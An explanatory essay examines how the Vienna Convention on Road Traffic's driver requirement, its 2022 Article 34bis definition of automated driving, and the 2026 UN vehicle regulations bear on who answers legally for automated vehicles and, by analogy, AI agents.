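# Who answers for an AI agent? The Vienna Convention's definition of automated driving as a model

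## The treaty rule that every vehicle has a driver able to control it

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from instructions that a programmer wrote line by line, and it may do things that nobody chose in advance. Such a system can steer a lorry or send an email, but it has no money to pay for damage, and no court can usefully fine it. Some person or company has to answer for what it does. There are usually several candidates: whoever built the system, whoever sold it, whoever switched it on and whoever was supposed to be watching it. The answerable party is the one who must by law pay compensation, suffer a penalty or put things right.

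Road traffic law faced this problem early because cars were among the first machines in public places to run on learned software, and traffic rules had for decades depended on a human driver. Two international treaties each require every moving vehicle to have a driver who is able to control it.

### The two conventions and the states they bind

The older treaty is the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1949), which governments concluded in Geneva to promote "the development and safety of international road traffic". (It is unrelated to the Geneva Conventions on the laws of war, signed the same year.) Bryant Walker Smith's *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2020) explains that two-thirds of the parties must explicitly accept an amendment to the 1949 convention, and that none has ever passed. By the 1960s this worried governments enough that the United Nations called a conference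 to write a replacement, the longer and much more detailed Vienna Convention of 1968. The Vienna Convention is easier to amend because parties that don't respond are counted as accepting. In 1993, a set of Polish amendments passed because fewer than a third of the parties had rejected them within twelve months.

The 1968 *Convention on Road Traffic*, known as the Vienna Convention, never fully replaced the 1949 *Convention on Road Traffic*. The United Nations status page for the 1949 treaty listed 103 parties in August 2026, including the United States, Japan, India, Canada and Australia. The page for the Vienna Convention listed 91 in April 2026, including Germany, France, Italy, Brazil and Russia. The United Kingdom signed the Vienna Convention in 1968 but did not ratify it until 2018. Spain, Mexico and South Korea signed it but never ratified it. The United States is not a party to it,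 and China is on neither list. Many states belong to both treaties. In 2020, Smith counted 133 states with obligations under at least one of them and 47 with obligations under both, and each treaty has gained members since.

Delegates disagree about what a state that joined both treaties still owes under the 1949 convention. The Vienna Convention ends the 1949 convention between its own parties. But France, for example, also made its 1949 commitments to the United States, which never joined the Vienna Convention, and some delegates think those commitments still stand. Smith compares this to a contract among three people, two of whom cannot cancel what they owe the third by making a new contract between themselves. The disagreement matters beyond treaty law because the driver rule appears in both treaties in nearly the same words, and one of the treaties is practically impossible to amend.

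Neither treaty binds drivers directly, because the subjects of international law are states. The rules apply to drivers through national legislation. Under Article 3(1) of the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), each party must ensure that its rules of the road "conform in substance" to the convention's second chapter, which contains the rules for drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. A legislature may add its own rules and omit rules for situations that do not arise in its territory, and it need not set penalties for breaking any of the convention's rules.

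That leaves room for much variety. The United Kingdom has declared that it complies with many of the rules through the Highway Code, an official handbook that partly restates legislation and partly gives advice. When Norway joined, it refused to accept Article 3 or the rule on ability to control, although it had entered no such reservation to the matching rule of 1949. Other countries have copied the convention's provisions into their traffic codes, and Smith suggests that these countries may be more likely to read the driver rules strictly.

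### Who counts as a driver, and what a driver must be able to do

Under Article 1(v) of the Vienna Convention, a driver is anyone who "drives" a vehicle, whether a car or a bicycle, or who guides cattle, flocks, or draught, pack or saddle animals along a road. The definition depends on what a person does, regardless of whether they own the vehicle, hold a licence or sit in a particular seat. A ten-year-old riding a bicycle and a farmer walking cows along a road are therefore both drivers, but a limousine owner reading in the back seat is not.

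The definition is also uninformative, since it explains "driver" only by the word "drives". The 1949 text also covered anyone "in actual physical control" of the vehicle or the animals, but the drafters of 1968 dropped those words. The convention did not describe the work of driving until July 2022, when an amendment defined it as "dynamic control" and treated the requirement of a driver as met while an automated driving system does that work lawfully. The amendment left the definition of "driver" unchanged, as the current text on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's legal database, confirms.

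A herd of cattle moves by itself, sees where it is going and mostly avoids hazards, yet the drafters counted the person walking beside it as a driver. The idea of a human driver for something that moves and perceives by itself was therefore in the text from the start. It is a weak precedent, however. A driver must be able to control a vehicle but only to "guide" animals, and the 1968 version merely recommends that national law require a driver for herds and pack animals. The 1949 version required a driver for draught and pack animals, but only required that cattle have someone with them.

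Article 8(1) sets a firm requirement for vehicles in one sentence: "Every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles shall have a driver." The word "moving", which the 1949 rule lacked, makes clear that a parked car does not need a driver.

Article 8(5) provides that the driver "shall at all times be able to control his vehicle". Like the two paragraphs before it, which cover the driver's physical and mental fitness and the knowledge and skill that driving takes, this is a rule about capacity. A motorist too drunk to brake in time breaks it even on an empty road where nothing goes wrong, while one who lifts both hands from the wheel for a second, and could put them back at once, arguably does not. Where the drafters wanted hands on the controls, they said so. Article 27 obliges cyclists to keep at least one hand on the handlebars, and riders of mopeds and motorcycles to keep both there except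 when signalling, but car drivers have no equivalent rule.

Article 13(1) is more demanding. A driver "shall in all circumstances have his vehicle under control", with enough command of it to take proper care and carry out any manoeuvre the situation calls for. This paragraph requires actual control, so it is a mistake to describe the treaty as requiring only the ability to control. The context narrows the requirement somewhat. The article's heading is "Speed and distance between vehicles", and the rest of the paragraph is about matching speed to the road, the load, the weather and the traffic, so that the driver can stop within the visible stretch of road. The corresponding 1949 rule, in Article 10, was narrower still and required the driver to have only the vehicle's speed under control.

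A later amendment, which Smith dates to 2006, added a rule about attention. In the consolidated text of the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), a driver must "at all times minimize any activity other than driving", and national law must forbid motorists to use a hand-held phone while the vehicle is moving. All of these provisions presuppose a human being. The law cannot require software or a company to be fit in body and mind.

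### "In control and responsible"

Most short accounts of the Vienna Convention reduce these articles to one principle. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, gives the usual wording, that the driver is "always fully in control and responsible" for how the vehicle behaves in traffic. Writers on automated driving often repeat the phrase.

The part about control is a fair paraphrase with some exaggeration. Article 13(1) does require control, but the word "fully" is an addition, and Article 8(5) requires only the ability to control the vehicle. The part about responsibility has much weaker support in the text, and whether it has any depends on what "responsible" means. The word has at least four senses, which people rarely need to separate in ordinary driving.

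Suppose a parcel firm's courier runs a red light in the firm's van and injures a cyclist. The courier was responsible for the driving in the sense of performing the task, and also in the sense of having a duty to stop at the light. The firm had duties of its own, such as keeping the brakes in order. In most legal systems the firm or its insurer will pay the compensation, because the law makes employers pay for wrongs that their staff commit in the course of work. The courier gets the punishment, a fine or points on a licence. If the firm set delivery times that nobody could meet lawfully, it may also bear some of the blame and perhaps be prosecuted.

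The Vienna Convention deals with two of these four senses, performing the task and owing duties. Article 1(v) defines a driver as someone who performs the task, and nearly all of the second chapter sets out drivers' duties, such as to give way, keep their distance, signal and slow down. The convention leaves compensation and punishment to national law. Under Article 3(1), states need not set penalties, and Article 3(8) lets each state keep its own rules on insuring drivers in traffic from abroad against third-party claims.

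Under Article 31 of the United Nations text, which covers accidents, anyone involved in a crash must stop and identify themselves to the others if asked. If someone has died or been seriously injured, they must also try to preserve any traces "which might be useful for determining responsibilities". The drafters evidently assumed that someone else would determine those responsibilities under some other law. States also agree to tell one another, on request, in whose name a vehicle involved in an accident abroad is registered. These provisions help a court or an insurer find the answerable party, but they do not specify who that is.

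The treaty's duties can still affect who pays for a crash. Courts in many countries treat the breach of a traffic rule as evidence of fault, so a duty that a legislature has copied from the convention into its own code can decide a claim for damages. Because this effect is indirect and varies by country, a change to the treaty's driver rule, such as the one the parties made in 2022, cannot by itself settle who pays.

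### Levels of automation

Engineers describe driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5 published by SAE International, a standards body. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, and at Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. The newspaper The Star describes the remaining levels in *UN* (2024). At Level 2 drivers must keep their attention on the traffic. At Level 3 the person is not driving while the system is on, but must take over when the system requests it. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready to step in quickly, at least within limited areas, and a Level 5 vehicle is fully autonomous. The scale describes how a person and a system divide the driving, but it does not assign liability to either.

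The treaty becomes harder to apply as the level of automation rises. A Level 2 driver is supposed to satisfy every article discussed above. At Level 3, someone in the car can still take control, which suits Article 8(5), but until they do, they do not have the vehicle under control in any ordinary sense and may be doing something other than driving. At Level 4 the car may be empty, and governments have disagreed for years about who, if anyone, is then its driver. That disagreement has not delayed the technical rules. In June 2026 a separate United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

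### AI agents and the parties around them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions through software tools. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent in this sense, but it becomes one when it can take actions such as booking a flight, changing a file or sending a payment, and chooses for itself which to take next.

GitHub's Copilot agent is a convenient example because more than one company is involved. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts software projects. An engineer can assign Copilot a job there, such as fixing a bug a customer reported. The agent then reads the code, edits files, runs tests and submits its changes for a person to review.

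Suppose the engineer works for a bank. The model developer is the company that trains the AI model the agent runs on. For Copilot, this may be OpenAI, Anthropic or another company, depending on which model the customer selects. GitHub is the agent provider, the company that builds a model into an agent and offers it to others. The bank is the deployer, because it puts the agent to work for its own purposes, and the engineer who gives the instructions is the user. Each tool or platform the agent acts through also has an owner. GitHub is one of these owners, because it hosts the bank's code. If the agent downloads a software library or calls a cloud service, other companies become involved, and they may never have heard of the bank. A hobbyist who uses Copilot on a project at home is both deployer and user.

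Smith expected the companies behind automated driving systems to keep supervising them after sale, updating their algorithms and maintaining their data, and so to combine a designer's work with an operator's. He thought that companies behind other automated systems might similarly "act through their systems". A single company often does all of this for a robotaxi, but three organizations share the work for Copilot. The model developer retrains the model, GitHub changes the instructions and tools around it, and the bank decides which of its projects the agent may touch.

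## What "dynamic control" means and what Article 34bis does

The Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, the United Nations body responsible for both traffic conventions, has discussed automated vehicles since the start of the century. Smith reports three readings of the driver rule among its delegates. Under the strictest, only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate is a driver, so a car with nobody at the controls breaks the treaty. Other delegates also count a human who sets the destination or tells the car to stop, so every automated vehicle can have a driver. Still others think the rule does not apply to automated driving, because the conventions do not provide for it.

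Each of these readings has a problem. The strict one fits the surrounding articles best, because they require drivers to do things like adjust their speed to the weather, which nobody can do by choosing a destination. But it would make driverless cars unlawful however safe they were. If choosing the destination were enough, a limousine passenger who gives the chauffeur an address would seem to be a driver too. And Article 8(1) covers "every moving vehicle", which does not obviously exclude vehicles that nobody had thought of in 1968.

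Smith expects that, with some exceptions, the strict reading will appeal more to civil-law countries that have copied the Vienna Convention into their traffic codes, and the looser ones to common-law countries that belong to the 1949 convention. Britain belongs to both treaties. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* states the British position that both were already flexible enough to allow automated vehicles.

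Some delegates feared that an unsettled rule would delay automated vehicles. Others feared that companies would deploy them anyway and that governments would get used to ignoring a treaty they had ratified. The obvious remedy was to amend the Vienna Convention to permit automated driving, but that would imply that the convention had forbidden it until then. The 1949 convention would also keep its own driver rule, so a state in both treaties might have to argue that the same car has a driver under one but not the other. Some parties hinted that they would act alone if the talks dragged on, for instance by leaving the Vienna Convention and rejoining with a reservation.

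Eight governments, including France, Sweden and Russia, submitted wording that avoided this problem in the *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020), a document of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum. Under this wording, the requirement of a driver is "deemed to be satisfied" while a lawful automated driving system is driving. This changes the law for states that read the rule strictly and confirms existing law for the others. The Department for Transport accordingly called the amendment "merely clarificatory" and saw no need for new British legislation. Smith describes the ambiguity as deliberate. It let delegates stop arguing about whether automated vehicles were lawful and start discussing the conditions for using them safely.

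### Article 8(5bis) and systems that assist a driver

The drafters had used the same device before. ("Bis", Latin for "twice", marks a provision inserted after an existing one with the same number.) By 2013 carmakers were selling systems that braked or corrected the steering automatically, and governments had begun to ask whether a motorist using one was still "able to control" the car. GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013) records rival texts from Germany, a group of five other countries and OICA, the international carmakers' association. GlobalAutoRegs' *Consistency between the Convention on Road Traffic (1968) and Vehicle Technical Regulations* (2014) summarises the formal amendment proposal that followed.

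Article 8(5bis), in force since March 2016, covers vehicle systems that "influence the way vehicles are driven". It treats these systems as compatible with the driver's duties of control in Articles 8(5) and 13(1) if they meet the international rules for building, fitting and using such equipment, or if the driver can override them or switch them off.

Article 8(5bis) therefore settles whether a driver who has help still meets the Convention's requirements for drivers. It does not change Article 8(1), which still requires somebody to be driving, so it does not make an empty car lawful. Article 34bis applies the same technique to Article 8(1).

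### The definition, word by word

The 2022 amendment added two definitions to Article 1. An automated driving system is a vehicle system of hardware and software that exercises dynamic control "on a sustained basis". Dynamic control means performing "all the real-time operational and tactical functions" that are "required to move the vehicle". These functions include controlling steering and speed, watching the road, responding to events in traffic, and planning and signalling manoeuvres.

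The phrase **"hardware and software"** distinguishes the machine from the person. It covers any technology, including hand-written rules and neural networks trained on video, no matter who owns the car. The definition requires a "vehicle system" but does not state that all of it must be on board, so it is unclear how it applies to a car steered by software in a distant data centre.

Engineers divide driving into three layers, and dynamic control covers only two of them, the tactical and the operational. On a trip to the airport, the strategic layer, which dynamic control excludes, is deciding to go, when to leave and which route to take. The tactical layer is choosing manoeuvres on the way, such as whether to overtake a lorry or wait behind it. The operational layer is turning the wheel and pressing the brake to carry out those choices, often in a fraction of a second.

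The treaty leaves out the strategic layer without mentioning it, while some legislatures exclude it expressly. The West Virginia Legislature's *Fully Autonomous Vehicle Act*, which uses the engineers' term "dynamic driving task" for much the same thing, excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destinations and waypoints. Under the treaty, a system can therefore count as driving without choosing where to go, just as a taxi driver can. But the treaty does not reserve that choice for a human. When a robotaxi company's dispatch software sends an empty car across town to wait for its next fare, no person has picked the destination, and the car's driving system still fits the definition. If the driver were whoever sets the destination, it would be hard to identify a driver in this case.

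The word "real-time" excludes work done before and after the drive, such as charging the battery, cleaning the sensors or updating the map. It also excludes some people who greatly influence the driving. An engineer who retrains the software overnight may change how ten thousand cars brake the next morning, but performs no real-time function in any of them.

**All** means that a system does not exercise dynamic control if a person has to perform even one of the functions, such as watching for cyclists or working the indicators. But only the functions "required to move the vehicle" count, and these depend on where the vehicle is. A system that works only on motorways does not need to handle pedestrian crossings.

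Engineers call the conditions a system is designed to work in, such as certain roads, speeds and weather, its operational design domain. West Virginia's definition applies whether or not a system has such limits, while FAME's *Automated driving system (ADS)* (2024), an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility, includes a specific domain in its definition. The treaty does not mention operational design domains, so a system confined to one district of a city can qualify, but any rule that it must stay there has to come from outside the treaty.

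**Sustained.** Automatic emergency braking takes over for a second or two and then stops, so it is not sustained. The text sets no minimum time, but the drafting history helps a little. The French version of the definition first used *ininterrompue* ("uninterrupted"), which the eight governments replaced with *prolongée* ("prolonged"). A system that drives for ten minutes, hands back control and later starts again can meet that wording.

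The treaty also differs from the engineering definitions in that Article 34bis applies only while the vehicle "is using" the system, whereas West Virginia and FAME both define a system by what it is "capable of" doing. When a technician drives a robotaxi out of the depot by hand, the technician is the car's driver, however capable its software is.

### The definition applied to five vehicles

The table assumes that each system is lawful where it operates.

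| System | Hardware and software | All real-time operational and tactical functions | Sustained | Human driver needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Yes | No, a person steers | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised hands-free driving | Yes | No, a person watches the road | Yes | Yes |
| Motorway traffic-jam system | Yes | Yes, while switched on | Yes | Not while it is on |
| Robotaxi | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
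| Remotely driven car | Yes, for the link | No, a person does them from a distance | No | Yes, but not in the car |

Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for the vehicle ahead, is the easy case. Engineers call it a *driving automation system*. *Driving automation system (DAS)* (2022), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, defines this as a system that performs "part or all" of the driving task. Only a system that performs all of it is an *automated driving system*. The similar names cause a good deal of confusion.

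Supervised hands-free driving is much harder to classify than the table suggests. The car steers, brakes and may change lanes, while a person watches and is ready to step in. At Level 2, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Level of Driving Automation*, the system performs part of the task and the driver takes over all of it whenever necessary. But if the car drives for an hour without the person touching anything, the software may have detected every hazard and responded to every event, which is all that dynamic control consists of. Someone who watched only the car's behaviour could not tell it from a car that needs no supervision.

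UNECE's explanatory note deals with this by excluding Article 8(5bis) systems from the new deeming clause. Vehicle regulations also treat supervised systems separately, under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). Both distinctions depend on the role the manufacturer has designed for the human, so the definition is less purely functional than it looks. If a company tells customers to keep watching, its product counts as driver assistance and the customer remains the driver, even if the software could manage alone. This makes sense for safety, because a few uneventful journeys do not prove that a system can do without its supervisor. But it also gives a company that wants to avoid the stricter rules a reason to keep asking for supervision.

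The traffic-jam system does exercise dynamic control. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, at first only up to 60 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). While the system is on, the occupant may stop watching the road but must respond to a request to take over. Waiting for that request is not one of the functions required to move the vehicle, so the system still performs all of them. Once the occupant takes the wheel, Article 34bis no longer applies and the car again needs a human driver, a role the occupant now fills.

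A robotaxi satisfies every element of the definition, though help from remote workers raises some doubt. If the car stops at a confusing road closure and a remote worker tells it which side to pass on, the worker has made something close to a tactical choice, but the car still steers and watches for traffic. If the worker steers the car around the closure, the worker has taken over the driving.

A car is remotely driven while a person in a control room operates it with a wheel and pedals, using the view sent by cameras and a radio link. The car contains plenty of hardware and software, but the person carries out the real-time functions. That person is the driver, wherever they sit, so the car needs no deeming clause. Article 8(5) is the difficult provision for remote driving, because a person whose video feed freezes cannot control the car until the feed returns.

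### The deeming clause and its conditions

A deeming clause treats a legal requirement as met whether or not it literally is. For example, a statute may treat a letter as delivered two days after posting, even if it hasn't arrived. Article 34bis treats the requirement in Article 8(1) this way. It does not make the software, the manufacturer, the owner or the passenger a driver.

The clause applies only if the automated driving system complies with both technical and operating rules. The technical rules are domestic vehicle regulations and any applicable international instrument on vehicles and their equipment. UNECE's note explains that these rules are the basis for type approval, in which an authority examines a design before sale, and for self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that the design complies. The operating rules are "domestic legislation governing operation". They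 may require the company to have a permit, limit the system to certain streets or regulate remote staff, and each party to the Convention may add requirements.

If either condition fails, the requirement for a driver is no longer deemed to be met. A company that runs robotaxis without the permit national law requires is therefore putting moving vehicles on the road without drivers, which breaches Article 8(1). It is less clear what happens when a properly authorised robotaxi runs a red light. Read literally, Article 34bis would mean that the car fails the driver requirement until the system complies with the law on operation again. The text does not settle the question, but a sensible court would probably ask whether the system was lawfully in use and treat the red light as a traffic offence.

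The article's last sentence limits its effect to the territory of the party whose rules the system meets. A car that may lawfully drive itself in Germany does not thereby gain permission to do so in Poland. According to UNECE's note, the reason is that no state should have to admit automated vehicles, or take steps to stop them, merely because another state allows them. The parties probably would not have agreed without this limit, but it is odd in a treaty meant to ease traffic across borders.

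The clause's geographical reach is also modest because neither China nor the United States is a party to the Vienna Convention. The two countries had about 8,000 private robotaxis in 2025, more than double the year before, according to an International Energy Agency count cited in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times. These fleets grew under national law, without Article 34bis.

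Article 34bis specifies when a vehicle may do without a human driver, but not who answers in the driver's place. The operating condition comes closest to doing so. Software cannot apply for a permit or pay a fine, so a law on operation will usually need to put its duties on some person or company. But the article does not require national law to do this. A state could approve a system, allow it on every road and leave open who must deal with the police after a crash, and the deeming clause would still apply. The amendment does not oblige states to make sure that the driver's usual duties are still fulfilled; the Department for Transport describes it as one that "enables" them to.

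### Whether the duty of control survives

Article 34bis refers only to the requirement that a vehicle have a driver. It does not mention the driver's duties of control in Articles 8(5) and 13(1). The drafters could easily have mentioned them, as they had in Article 8(5bis) a few years earlier.

A lawyer could argue from this silence that both duties continue, because a law that treats the car as if it had a driver should do so consistently, and a driver must be able to control the vehicle. A human, perhaps the person in the driver's seat or a remote worker with a stop button, would then have to keep that ability even while the system drives.

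The better argument is probably that the duties in Articles 8(5) and 13(1) lapse when nobody is driving, because they apply to drivers. An empty robotaxi has no one inside who could take control, so if Article 8(5) still required such a person, Article 34bis would permit almost nothing that the strict reading had forbidden. Lawyers generally avoid interpretations that leave an amendment without effect. Article 8(5bis) addresses these duties because it concerns cars that still have a driver, which would explain why Article 34bis doesn't mention them.

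These rules are harder to apply to the occupant of a car with a traffic-jam system. Someone who is reading a film review at 50 km/h while the system drives is not driving in the sense of Article 1(v), so Article 8(5) and the treaty's ban on hand-held phones should not apply until that person takes over. But some states may continue to class the occupant as the driver, in which case both rules seem to apply. As Smith notes, the Global Forum has identified circumstances in which drivers may do other things despite the 2006 rule on attention, which reduces the problem.

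If the duties lapse, no human has a treaty duty to control an automated vehicle, so the requirement that the vehicle be under control has to come from the rules that the system must meet.

### How the 2026 regulations fill the technical condition

When Article 34bis took effect on 14 July 2022, states had few common technical rules to apply. The European Commission (2022) issued type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles three weeks later, and Regulation No. 157 covered lane keeping. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body for vehicle standards, adopted a much broader set of rules in two votes under two agreements.

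More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in the first vote, according to The Straits Times, and they unanimously backed what is now UN Regulation No. 185. Parties to that agreement accept one another's approvals, so a manufacturer can sell an approved vehicle in all of them without further checks. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted for matching rules, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition.

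Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that they have six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote. The Global Technical Regulation needs national action before it binds any manufacturer. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, each party is expected to start incorporating all or part of it into national law, and to give written reasons if it decides that it cannot.

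The new rules adopt the engineers' concept of the dynamic driving task. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as all the tactical and operational work of driving, including lights and signals. This closely matches the treaty's concept of dynamic control. Manufacturers must show that their system performs the whole task at least as safely as a competent human driver while obeying traffic rules. This requirement turns the control that Article 8(5) demands of a person into a performance standard for a machine.

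Most vehicle regulations prescribe a test that a product passes or fails, such as stopping from a given speed within a given distance. That approach suits automated driving badly, because nobody can list every situation that a car will meet. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group, in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), explained that the new rules rely less on such tests than on three other things:

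- A **safety case** is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists simulation, test-track trials and real-world driving as the required sources of evidence.
- A **safety management system** is the set of procedures by which the company finds and deals with risks. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft extended it from development to the years after sale, with periodic internal and external audits.
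- **Monitoring in service** means that the manufacturer keeps checking how its vehicles perform on the road and reports what it finds. The vehicles must also record safety-relevant data, which can help investigators work out what happened in a crash.

The rules distinguish between features that need a person ready to take over and those that do not. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a security vendor's summary, a system that needs such a person must check that they are ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safer condition.

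Driving systems must respond to "events in the road traffic". The technical rules have to settle what counts as one, and some of the definitions are still in dispute. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that the organisation Sentient Futures proposed in May to count animals as road users. The draft already listed animal behaviours that a system should expect. Some experts asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision.

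A system approved under Regulation No. 185 will meet much of the technical condition in any state that applies both the regulation and Article 34bis, but approval does not meet the operating condition. A manufacturer may be able to sell a car in a country where the car is not yet allowed to drive itself because the legislature has passed no law on operation.

The regulations do identify one company, the manufacturer, and place continuing duties on it. Those duties, owed to regulators, are to prove that the design is safe and to keep monitoring it. National law decides whether the manufacturer must also compensate an injured cyclist and whether to treat the system's driving as the manufacturer's own.

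The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American carmakers' trade association, objected that several definitions in the draft were too vague. It also said the safety case had to fit the American regulatory system, in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles against objective standards and no authority approves a design in advance. The objection has some force, since someone has to judge an argument about acceptable risk. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules as a beginning but warned against treating them as definitive proof that the technology works.

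Governments are already preparing revisions. A guide to interpreting the rules could come up for adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also lists plans for at least two rounds of amendments. The working group responsible is due to meet in The Hague from 7 December 2026, and its agenda includes the handover from automated driving to supervised assistance, when a person who was not driving becomes the driver again.

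### The separate treaty on automated vehicles

Article 34bis leaves each state to set the duties of those involved in using an automated car. Vehicle regulations cannot create duties for everyone involved, so some governments had suggested a new convention on automated driving even before the 2022 amendment. Smith explains that a new treaty could turn the recommendations of a 2018 Global Forum resolution, such as that automated systems should obey traffic rules, into binding obligations. It could also address the companies that develop the vehicles, which the existing traffic conventions do not.

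The new treaty would not fully solve the problem, because a state that thinks the 1949 convention forbids automated driving would still owe every party outside the new treaty an obligation not to allow it.

A United Nations expert group is working on a legal instrument for "the use of automated vehicles in traffic". *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (United Nations, 2025) lists sessions on it in September and on 8 December 2025. At the end of 2025 the instrument was still being drafted, and the binding treaty law on automated driving consisted of Article 34bis and its two definitions.

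## Performing the task and answering for it

When a human drives, the person who performs the task usually also gets the fine. Article 34bis separates the two by letting an automated driving system do the driving. If an empty car runs a red light, a police officer still needs a name to put on the ticket. Even an exact definition of driving doesn't provide one, so another rule has to connect the system to a person or company.

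Nynke Vellinga (2019) looked for that rule in *Automated driving and its challenges to international traffic law*. She first concluded that nobody connected with a fully automated car was already its driver under the two conventions, then compared four ways to revise or reinterpret the treaties. The 2022 amendment has since dealt with the driver requirement in another way, but her analysis still matters because the amendment left open who answers for the driving.

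### How courts identify a driver

The Vienna Convention's circular definition of a driver gives courts little guidance. The French delegate at the 1949 conference objected to the same circularity, saying that this "was not to define the word at all". The French text of the 1949 treaty therefore refers to people who take charge of a vehicle's direction or have effective control of it. National courts have worked out the rest of the definition, not always in the same way.

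Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2017 that a driver is someone who starts to set a vehicle in motion, keeps it moving, or is generally busy operating it or dealing with traffic. A motorist who pulls over for reasons unrelated to traffic usually remains the driver until the engine is off.

To decide who is driving, Dutch courts ask whether a person influences the vehicle's speed or direction by operating its controls, regardless of where that person is. In a 2005 case the Dutch Supreme Court treated a passenger who pulled the handbrake as the driver at that moment. Someone who walks beside a car with its engine running and steers through the open window is also its driver. So is a person in a car on a tow rope, if they can influence its direction.

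Vellinga concludes from these rulings that a driver decides on speed and direction by operating at least some of the controls, on the spot and with immediate effect. The passenger who used the handbrake meets that test for a second or two. It is much harder to find anyone who meets it in a self-driving car.

### Manufacturer, user and system

The manufacturer has more influence over an automated car's driving than anyone else. It chooses the cameras and radars and can decide how far the car stays behind the one in front. Vellinga still rejects it as the driver, because the conventions' rules on permits and fitness show that "driver" means a human being. The manufacturer would also struggle to meet the "on the spot" requirement, since it makes most of its choices long before the journey.

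The user is human but does not drive. Someone who summons a car after buying groceries chooses where it goes, but not when it brakes or swerves. This is still true if they change the destination halfway, because the system still works out every manoeuvre. But Vellinga allows that a user who pulls the emergency brake, if the car has one, is arguably the driver for that moment, like the passenger with the handbrake.

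The system makes its decisions on the spot, but it is not a person. The American regulator NHTSA nevertheless once identified a system as the driver. Google had designed a car without a steering wheel or pedals, and asked how to apply equipment standards that referred to a driver. The federal definition described the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control, which this car lacked. NHTSA (2016) replied that, since nobody inside could drive the car, "driver" was better read as meaning "whatever (as opposed to whoever)" drove it.

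NHTSA's letter was much narrower than IEEE Spectrum's *A Google Car Can Qualify As A Legal Driver* suggested. The article reported it as a determination that a computer system can be a car's legal driver, but NHTSA wrote that defining the driver as the system "does not end the inquiry". For example, one standard requires warning lights to be visible to the driver. NHTSA agreed that this now meant visible to the system, but it had no procedure for testing whether software can see a light. Another standard requires a foot control for the brakes, which did not fit a system without feet. NHTSA said it could not remove that requirement by interpretation, so Google would need an exemption or a new rule. The interpretation also applied only to the design that Google had described.

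Equipment standards use the word "driver" mostly to specify where a manufacturer should put things. Vellinga calls this driver a passive object, whereas the driver in the traffic conventions has duties. NHTSA could also safely call software a driver because American law already made the manufacturer responsible for certifying that the car met the standards and for keeping it free of safety defects. When Anthony Foxx, then the transport secretary, welcomed the letter, he stressed that the burden of proving safety remained on the manufacturers, according to IndustryWeek's *Google car could be its own driver*.

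### A crash that nobody foresaw

The four proposals are easiest to compare on a case in which nobody made an obvious mistake. Suppose a car without pedals or a steering wheel is taking a commuter to work. A van with an open rear door has stopped just before a pedestrian crossing. The car's software learned to drive from recorded traffic, in which nearly every van with an open door was parked for a delivery, so it treats such vans as parked. No engineer chose this, and no test revealed it. The car overtakes the van at 40 km/h and hits a woman on the crossing.

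The car has plainly broken the traffic rule in Article 11(9) of the Vienna Convention, under which a vehicle may not overtake another that has stopped at a crossing unless it is going slowly enough to stop at once for a pedestrian. The woman needs compensation, and the authorities will want to know whom to fine and who must correct the software. Vellinga notes that a no-fault compensation scheme would pay the woman without anyone having to find a liable person. The authorities would still have to find out whom to pursue.

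### Rules for the vehicle and a named person to answer

Autopilots have long flown aircraft and steered ships, and the traffic rules for air and sea already separate performing the task from answering for it. Under Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right. The rule applies to the aircraft, whoever or whatever is flying it. A separate provision makes the pilot-in-command responsible for compliance "whether manipulating the controls or not".

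The 1972 collision regulations for ships have a similar structure. Two power-driven vessels meeting head-on must each turn to starboard. The regulations add that nothing in them excuses the vessel, its owner, its master or its crew from the consequences of neglecting the rules.

Vellinga explains that copying this on the road would require the parties to drop the requirement that every vehicle have a driver, address the rules of conduct to vehicles, and make some person or company responsible for each vehicle's compliance. "Drivers overtaking shall" would become "Vehicles overtaking shall", a form the Convention already uses in Article 11(9). Some rules, such as the requirement to wear a seat belt, could stay as they are.

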